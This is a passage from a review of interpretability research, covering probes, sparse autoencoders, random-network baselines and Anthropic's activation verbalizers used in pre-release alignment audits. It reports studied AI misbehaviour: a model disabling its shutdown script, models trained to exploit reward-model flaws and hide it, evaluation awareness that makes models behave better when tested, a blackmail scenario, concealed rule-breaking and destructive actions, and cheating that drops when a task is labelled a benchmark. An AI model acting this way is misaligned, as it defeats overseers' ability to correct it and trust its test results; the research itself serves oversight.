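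The two studies seem to disagree about whether a good predictor of behaviour has to be a cause of it, but they made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared many models and found a signal that reliably predicted a behaviour even though it worked against that behaviour. This is possible because a side effect of learning a rule can distinguish the models that learned it from those that did not. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to one model, and concluded that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. A side effect that is present for every input cannot distinguish one input from another, but a step in the calculation can, because it may go wrong on some inputs and not others.

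The two groups also made different kinds of prediction. Li and colleagues made theirs without running the models on any unfamiliar strings. Huang and colleagues had to run the model several times on each new input before they could judge its answer. Their method could flag a particular answer as untrustworthy for a user, but developers could not use it to identify in advance which inputs would cause trouble.

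A sign that has nothing to do with the cause of a behaviour may be good enough to predict it. Li and colleagues defend this view by appealing to instrumentalism, the position in the philosophy of science that theories are meant to predict what can be observed, whether or not the things they describe are real. Their account of the heads would not count as a mechanistic explanation under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, because it doesn't trace a causal chain from input to output. Whether a sign is also a cause matters in practice when someone wants to change the model. An engineer who disabled the common kind of hierarchical head to stop a model from following the nesting rule would have made it follow the rule more closely. The toxic persona feature is more useful because its activity distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, and changing it also changed the models' behaviour.

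### Scoring explanations by the failures they foresee

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that it should be standard to require claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Ordinary tests summarise what a model has already done. A good interpretation, they argue, should point to inputs on which the model will fail, including kinds of failure that no existing test covers.

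They illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" from English into Spanish, which requires choosing a grammatical gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might represent doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might represent men, in which case it may not be. Both explanations fit all the training data, and ablating the neuron would have the same effect on that data under either one. Their predictions differ only for cases missing from the data, such as a female doctor. A researcher who noticed that the two ideas were entangled inside the model could test it on female doctors before anyone complained about a translation.

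Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards and find that none meets all three. They rate sparse autoencoders as possibly falsifiable and possibly predictive but not reproducible, partly because the features depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. They rate attention patterns as meeting none of the standards. An earlier paper, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), supports some of this pessimism. It found that readable attention patterns in models trained on bracket strings can be misleading about how the models work. But given Li and colleagues' results, the verdict on prediction is too harsh, at least for very small models. Lee and colleagues' own proposal is still mostly a research plan. They suggest several geometric measures that might reveal entangled concepts and note that each would predict different failures, but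 they do not choose between them.

A competition now tests the idea on much stronger models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, which is based on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), where AI systems solve difficult maths problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still be right after the change or will fail on most of the altered versions.

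The organisers can produce as many altered versions of a problem as they need because mathematicians have written the solutions as short programs. For one problem about a triangle, the program recalculates the answer whenever the side lengths change. Other changes reword the problem, rename its variables, or add typing errors or irrelevant details. Some remove a necessary fact to test whether the model will report that no solution exists. These changes can make even strong models less accurate. Rewording the triangle problem cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another problem cut that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 30%.

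The organisers of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge planned to use 150 problems for development and keep 30 secret for the final test. With at least eight models, that would give about 240 test cases. In a trial on one model with 8 billion weights, a simple probe predicted correctly 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence while writing its reasoning was correct 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures varied by 7 to 10 percentage points between parts of the data, so the probe may have been barely better than chance. The challenge's website (AIMO Interpretability Challenge, 2026) lists 25 October 2026 as the deadline for entries and 11 December as the date of the workshop where the organisers plan to present the results.

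The contest is a much harder test than a well-chosen example, because the organisers hold the answers and entrants cannot pick the cases that suit their method. But entrants may use output probabilities and other statistics that don't require looking inside the model, as well as weights and activations. An entry could therefore win by predicting well without explaining anything about the model. In another 2026 contest, Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, entrants predict whether AI systems answered test questions correctly, and they don't have to examine the systems' internals. To learn what interpretability adds, the AIMO organisers would need to compare the best entry that uses activations with the best one that uses only a model's outputs, on the same problems.

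## When simple methods beat Google DeepMind's explanations

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, it reported that ordinary probes had done better than the autoencoders on a practical task.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made the comparison on a practical task because nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model to check an autoencoder's features against. They reasoned that if features were ever going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for something that simpler methods could not easily do.

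### Detecting harmful intent

The task was to recognise prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. The researchers trained the probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model, using 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and these still counted as harmful when the jailbreak got the model to comply. Other prompts included harmful text but made a harmless request, such as counting the words in it.

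The main test used 3,850 prompts from different collections, with types of jailbreak and harmless request that did not appear in training. One type asked only for synonyms of key words in the harmful text.

An ordinary probe can use every number in the residual stream. Smith and colleagues compared it with probes limited to one or a few of an autoencoder's features. They expected the limited probes to work better on new jailbreaks, because a probe with thousands of numbers to choose from can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, while one limited to a few meaningful features should settle on those that really indicate harm.

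The ordinary probe instead did better than the probes that used the autoencoder's features. It scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, on the same scale that Li and colleagues used for their forecasts, where guessing would score 0.5. Probes with a single feature could not properly separate even the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

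One reason is that autoencoders lose information. In the earlier toy case, an autoencoder might rewrite the activations (3, 5, 2.2) as (3, 5, 2), and a probe that needed the missing 0.2 would fail. To measure this loss, Smith and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's version of the activations. This lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues couldn't establish what else made the autoencoder do badly, but they suspected a mixture of two causes. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have done badly. Or the model may contain those concepts and the autoencoder may have missed them or captured them imprecisely, which better training could fix.

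The features did help the researchers find flaws in their data, but the scores don't reflect this. While preparing the data, they found that a feature for question marks was very good at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and similar flaws before the comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

But simpler methods may also be able to find such flaws. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that methods without features detected misleading patterns and poor data just as well as autoencoders. According to Smith and colleagues, that study covered many kinds of datasets, and probes built on features rarely performed better, mostly when many of the labels were wrong. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent. Anthropic had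 found that features were slightly better for detecting misuse of biology.

Google DeepMind's team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment". It thought that the field had invested too much in them and that they were unlikely to transform interpretability, but it kept them for investigating mysterious behaviour.

The winning probe may be enough for a company that only wants to flag harmful requests, but it does not explain how Gemma processes them.

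### The pragmatic position

In December 2025 the team turned this experience into a general policy in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, dropping complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main aim. The paper recommends that researchers instead choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for one expected in future models. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning or changing the prompt, and developing complicated ones only when those fail.

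The team thought it had wasted time by judging autoencoders on how accurately they reproduced activations with a given number of features. The error kept falling, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

Its example of the simple approach concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes resisted being shut down. While the model was solving a series of maths problems, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown.

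The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown had absolute priority, the model always complied. They never looked at its activations. The model's compliance is good evidence that it had been confused, though a model with some real tendency to resist shutdown might also obey a firmer instruction.

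A proxy task can mislead researchers too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test full of such admissions but still miss every lie that a model planned more carefully.

The team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. While studying why models make things up, researchers it supervised came across features that seemed to show whether a model knew anything about a particular person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts instead of admitting ignorance, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. The team also continued to release tools for outside researchers, including Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the collection of autoencoders that Smith and colleagues had tested.

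Neel Nanda, a member of the team and one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, has become more pessimistic about the field's original goal. The podcast host Robert Wiblin said in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the project was "probably dead".

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A poor score on one task doesn't show that an autoencoder's features are meaningless, but features can also look meaningful in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues took Pythia models, a family of open models for research, replaced their weights with random numbers, and trained autoencoders on them. They used a common automated test, in which an AI system describes each feature and the researchers check how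 well the description predicts when the feature is active. In many settings, the features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones.

A random network can score well on this test because it still converts the same word into the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder could find a feature that is active whenever "dog" appears. "The word dog" would describe that feature accurately, although the network has learned nothing about dogs. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned in training. But some features seem to do more than detect words. Steering with the toxic persona feature, for example, changed GPT-4o's behaviour in a way that a word detector could hardly explain.

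*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a general problem. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard methods, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because they had tested many small regions without correcting for false alarms. With 10,000 regions and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about 500 would seem to respond by chance.

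Correcting for the number of tests solves the salmon's problem but not the problem of random networks, where the patterns can be far too strong for coincidence. The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on many randomised copies. If B is the number of copies and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 100 random copies, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the trained network and about 0.10 if nine do.

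The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe:

| What the probe read | Model | Result against 100 randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive | BERT | No layer did significantly better |
| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb | BERT | Only the middle layers did significantly better |
| The location of a named place | Pythia-160M | The final layers did significantly better |

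In the first case, probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, easily beat guessing. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have concluded that the model had learned to represent sentiment.

Much of the world map that language models seemed to contain in the third case was already in the original table of tokens, before any layer had processed the place names. The table accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The randomised copies kept this table and had random weights only in their layers, and a probe on their final layer still accounted for about 38%. The trained layers do improve the map.

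*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves open the possibility that the other layers of BERT contain information about grammar, but this information may come from the words themselves, without any help from the layers above. The same check would be useful for the probe that detected harmful intent. If the probe were also nearly perfect on a randomised Gemma, it would still be good at detecting harmful intent, but its accuracy would not be evidence that Gemma understands harm.

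### When several explanations fit

Comparison with random networks can show that an explanation describes something real in a trained model, but not that it is the only possible explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence allows only one answer, and explanations of neural networks are often not identifiable.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a tiny example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. One researcher says that A alone produces the output and another says that B does. Both are right about every possible input:

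| Explanation | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone produces the output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone produces the output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either neuron is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The real network behaves as in the last row. To discover this, the researchers have to force one neuron to a value it would not normally take while the other stays at 0. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two wrong explanations are equally simple and both are simpler than the correct one.

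Something similar could happen with ordinary prompts. Suppose a model refuses any request that contains violent language or asks for dangerous instructions, and every harmful prompt in a test does both. The explanation "the model refuses violent language" would correctly predict every result in the test, but it would wrongly predict that the model will answer a politely worded request for dangerous instructions.

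Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. In all cases, they found more than one explanation that met the field's usual standards. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms passed causal tests on the same network.

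These networks were far smaller than a language model, but there is no obvious reason for the problem to disappear in larger networks, which have more redundant parts. More interventions can rule out more wrong explanations, as in the table above, but researchers studying a large model do not know in advance which interventions will do so.

The result complicates the view, held by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that each network contains one underlying explanation. That explanation may exist, but researchers often can't identify it from the usual evidence. Researchers who accept several explanations still need to say which ones their experiments have ruled out.

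### Whether practical success is enough

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that this difficulty applies to Google DeepMind's pragmatic position as soon as someone relies on a tool in a new setting. A tool that works is useful even if nobody has found the true mechanism, but they say its success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also lead to success on the proxy but failure on the real goal.

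Claims about a model fall into three levels, in a scheme that follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level covers associations, such as when a probe can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a harmful request. The second covers effects. If changing the activations makes refusals more common, the change has an effect, at least on the prompts the researchers tried. The highest level covers what would have happened in a particular case, for example whether a certain change would have stopped a jailbreak that succeeded. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next level up.

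Researchers often blur these levels. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments. For instance, a paper may say that part of a model "encodes" a concept when the researchers have only trained a probe to read the concept from it.

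Joshi and colleagues propose stating what data would be needed to single out an explanation. If happy texts in a dataset are always about holidays and sad ones are always about illness, no analysis of that dataset alone can separate mood from topic. A researcher who knows this can collect sad texts about holidays. Joshi and colleagues likewise attribute the failure of autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data to training data that did not determine which features should carry over.

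Their argument is correct, but its practical importance depends on the task. A company can retest a detector of harmful prompts whenever a new jailbreak appears, so it can find out fairly easily when the detector stops working. It cannot do this for deception by a future model that behaves well whenever anyone tests it. Success on today's proxies is therefore weakest as evidence about future deception, which is one of the main problems the pragmatic approach is meant to help with. Joshi and colleagues don't have a ready solution either, since they accept that claims at the highest level are exceptionally difficult to establish.

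### The argument from complexity

Even if all of these criticisms are correct, better experiments could still find the right mechanism. But in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that there is a mechanism simple enough for people to understand. They argue that language models are complex systems in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, like the brain or the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules.

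They also argue that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model that did the same. A longer summary might capture the general pattern but would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

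Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performed one task. They found a group of parts that seemed responsible, but those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent" and recommend a top-down approach, in which researchers would study and adjust patterns across many neurons, such as one for honesty, without tracing the steps of the computation.

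The argument about size is strong against a short explanation of an entire model but much weaker against an explanation of one behaviour. A paragraph can describe the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, even though nobody could build Claude from it. The concern about unusual cases still applies, because that description did not correctly predict every answer when researchers suppressed parts of the circuit.

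Top-down methods also have trouble identifying causes. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a pattern that changes a model's honesty when researchers add it may combine several concepts, and it may not be the pattern the model itself uses.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers that AI researchers have less reason to give up than biologists, because they study systems that people designed. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that the explanations will be short. Biologists also do much of their work at the level of cells and organs, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

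A mechanism that seemed complicated but turned out to be simple would be better evidence. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher who still hopes for full understanding, describes something close to this. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model chooses the right name in sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the neurons. The essay reports that newer circuits for behaviours of similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person can often fully understand one in a day.

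However, these circuits come from new models that the researchers trained to be easy to interpret. The essay's author guesses that the method could extend to existing models, but says that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. A commenter objected that to be certain about even one answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model could change it, and that no human can keep track of that much detail.

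Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that nobody will ever hold a complete explanation of a large language model in their head, but they judge the field's results too harshly. Potts lists several cases in which studying a network's internals led to better models, beginning with an image classifier in 2013.

Potts is much less confident about safety. He points out that, as far as the public knows, no circuit or feature helped find or fix GPT-4o's flattery. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he writes, he would rely for now on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to stop working eventually.

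## Looking inside Claude before release

Anthropic now uses interpretability in its alignment audits, which look for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model before its release. Nobody knows in advance what an audit of a new model should find, so researchers have tested their methods on models in which someone had deliberately planted something to detect.

### An audit with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the secret aim of getting high scores from reward models, the separate models that score answers during training, even where the scoring was faulty. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that listed 52 such faults. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower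 scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these faults and to conceal that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes the successes largely to the training data. The game's results alone aren't enough to confirm this, because the team that failed had neither the data nor the internals.

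*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a later experiment that helps to separate the two. AI agents repeated the audit using a sparse autoencoder. They could succeed when the autoencoder's training text included the invented documents, but failed when it did not. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating data. That would be less useful with a real model, because the data behind a bad aim might be extremely rare, or no specific data might be responsible.

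Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per investigation. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. This tool used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

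The tools that read or changed activations did less well. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Steering the models towards honesty made the agent less successful. Part of the problem was that the agent often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence a tool had given it, so a better investigator might get more out of the same tools.

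### Translating activations into words

An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in ordinary English. Investigators can read its output directly, whereas they have to work out what a sparse autoencoder's features mean. Anthropic used one to examine Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published the training method a month later, under the name natural language autoencoder. It works like this:

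1. Researchers run a text through the model they want to study and record the activation *h* at one token, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of that model, receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second copy with its later layers removed, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own version of the activation, *ĥ*.
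4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it smaller still.

This resembles checking a translation by having someone else translate it back. Researchers score the result as 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖²/E‖h − h̄‖², where h is the original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over many examples. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from the activations was 10 for h̄ and 3 for the reconstructions, the score would be 0.7. Anthropic's finished versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

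An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the method needs an initial round of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer therefore starts by learning what Claude finds plausible, without any verified descriptions of what the activations contain.

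### Invented details and private codes

The descriptions often include false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. When they applied it to a text about Korean historical records, another description named a specific historical source that was not in the text.

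Anyone can catch these mistakes by reading the prompt, but false claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way. The researchers' advice on which claims to trust is based entirely on claims about the text. They found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this was too noisy to judge any single claim reliably.

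The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved, so the reconstruction score is a poor measure of truth. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to recover the activation. If the verbalizer always wrote "Paris" when the activation was about Rome, the reconstructor could learn to read "Paris" as Rome, and the score would be excellent. When verbalizers and reconstructors were trained together in an artificial setting where the right answers were known, they consistently developed private codes of this kind.

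Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the information does not depend on exact wording. This is evidence against some codes but not against the Paris one, because a French translation would still contain the word "Paris".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the related objection that a text can pick out an activation without explaining it. A fingerprint similarly identifies a person without describing them. Anthropic itself calls the method non-mechanistic. Nobody understands how the verbalizer arrives at a description, either. It could infer something from the activation that the model never worked out, and report it as the model's thought.

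Even so, some of the descriptions have passed stricter tests. The researchers edited the description of the carrot couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering pattern. About half the time, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme to match, with lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The language appeared in the descriptions long before the model wrote any of it, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was not English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples. This search began with evidence from inside the model, unlike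 OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on models that had learned to keep a word secret. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

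Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the audit of the model that secretly tried to please reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that AI auditors without the training data found the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had the descriptions, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. The improvement avoids the main weakness of the earlier result, which depended on searching the training data.

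But the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even with help that an auditor of a new model would lack. Earlier research had shown which layer contained a feature for reward-model bias, and the researchers trained their verbalizer on that layer. Descriptions from a verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but never connected them to reward models. Auditors who could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the fictional Oxford study, did well without the descriptions and no better with them.

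### Signs that Mythos Preview recognised tests

Anthropic most wants to know whether a model can tell when someone is testing it. A model with this ability, called evaluation awareness, might behave well in an audit and differently elsewhere. Investigators can count remarks like "this looks like a test" in what the model writes, but it may also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

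Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanied the model, tries to measure both. In the company's automated audits, another AI system invents a scenario and plays the people in it. Anthropic removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, then used the verbalizer just before each of the model's turns.

| What Anthropic found | Share of the model's turns in audits |
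|---|---|
| No sign of evaluation awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous signs | 9.4% |
| Evaluation awareness, mostly unstated | 7.6% |

In one scenario, the model was the shopping assistant of an illegal online marketplace, and a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused, citing nuclear proliferation. Nothing it wrote suggested that it doubted the situation was real, but the verbalizer described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

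For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its employees' real work with the model in Claude Code, a programming tool. Only seven turns, roughly 0.3%, showed signs of evaluation awareness. The gap suggests that the verbalizer detects something real, but the audits were also far more dramatic than ordinary programming, which may explain part of the difference. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

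Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this more carefully with Opus 4.6. Nobody can observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so they made changes that should affect this and checked whether the descriptions changed too. The descriptions mentioned testing more often when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and less often when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic either reduced these mentions or left them unchanged. For real conversations, including a set that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round safeguards, the descriptions rarely mentioned testing.

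This is good evidence that the descriptions can track evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show that the percentages are accurate. For Opus 4.6, the researchers counted a transcript as aware if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that referred to testing. Checking 200 tokens would probably have given a higher figure. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model explicitly wrote out its suspicions, but even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention them.

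Anthropic also had a probe for Mythos Preview, built from prompts with and without a statement that they were tests. Its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. Anthropic reasonably had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged, but weak agreement means that at least one method was often wrong or that the two measured different things. The 7.6% figure is based on the verbalizer and stated awareness, without confirmation from the probe.

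### Whether the awareness changed its behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test affects what the model does, Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from evaluation awareness and repeated its audits. Misbehaviour increased moderately. The model's willingness to help people misuse it rose most. Its tendency to deceive users rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Steering with unrelated patterns had smaller effects or none.

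The early version therefore probably behaved somewhat better in tests because it recognised them as tests. Even with the steering, it misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without steering. The final version may differ. The steering was also weak, because stronger steering made the model produce broken text. Some awareness could therefore have remained, in which case the experiment would underestimate the effect of awareness.

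During training, the verbalizer sometimes indicated that the model was reasoning about how a grader would judge its work, although the model wrote nothing about grading. Anthropic says it did not run this sort of experiment to test whether the hidden reasoning affected the model's output. In one of its two examples, the sparse autoencoder found no feature for awareness of grading. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because the signs appeared on about a tenth of the tokens, and it suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but it means relying on the verbalizer, which is known to invent details, without support from the autoencoder.

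In a few rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview also broke a rule and then concealed what they had done.

Other experiments show how hard it can be to predict behaviour from a feature. Anthropic studied destructive actions, such as deleting files that a user had not asked the model to delete. Steering the model towards calm and relaxation made such actions more common, while steering it towards frustration and paranoia made them less common. The calmer model deliberated less before it acted. In conversations without steering, positive emotion patterns were also stronger just before a destructive action than in similar cases where the model stopped to think.

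Unexpectedly, strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code often made the model recognise the danger and refuse to continue in a case where it had been hunting for login credentials. In some other settings, moderate strengthening encouraged misbehaviour and further strengthening suppressed it. Monitoring whether such a feature is active is therefore not enough to determine whether the model is about to break a rule or stop itself. Like the hierarchical heads in Li and colleagues' bracket models, a feature can be associated with a behaviour and still work against it.

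Anthropic had little success explaining how training changed these behaviours inside the model, because the effects of individual features often changed as training went on. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases or commands worked better, and, as with the goblins, the training history was easier to find than the mechanism.

### How Anthropic has used the evidence since

Anthropic first tried an early verbalizer on Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and its system cards have regularly included evidence from inside the model since Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while representing them internally as transgressions. It also found significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading, which the model did not always state, and introduced more detailed ways to measure them.

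The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a second model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the evidence linked Claude's recognition of a test to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

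The 7.6% figure for Mythos Preview and the later 43% figure measure different things, so they do not show that awareness has risen. The 7.6% counts single turns, while the 43% counts whole transcripts, which contain many turns and therefore more chances for a sign to appear. The later measure is stricter in one respect, because it requires a link to a choice.

In a post, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a model that recognised a test might behave better than usual or might only phrase its answer more carefully, and these would have very different implications for its test results.

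Outsiders can measure some of this effect without looking inside the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which models worked on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by mentioning that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative and comes from one task over a couple of days. If it holds more widely, good behaviour in an obvious test will be weak evidence of how the newer model behaves elsewhere.

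Internal evidence has led Anthropic to change how it trains models. It fixed some problems in the training of Mythos Preview after a system monitoring the model's features flagged them. It did not use the features themselves as a training signal, which was probably wise, given that the model in Google's accidental experiment learned to leave cheating out of its written reasoning.

There is no public sign that such evidence has led Anthropic to withhold or delay a model. The company did hold back Mythos Preview from general release, but that was because the model could find and exploit software flaws. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, says Anthropic reported more stated evaluation awareness than in other recent models but kept its estimate of the overall risk from misalignment at "very low". Anthropic also released Opus 5.5, although the model's *System Card* (2026),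 referring to a risk report from the month before, shows that the estimate had risen to "low" by September.

### What a clean audit can rule out

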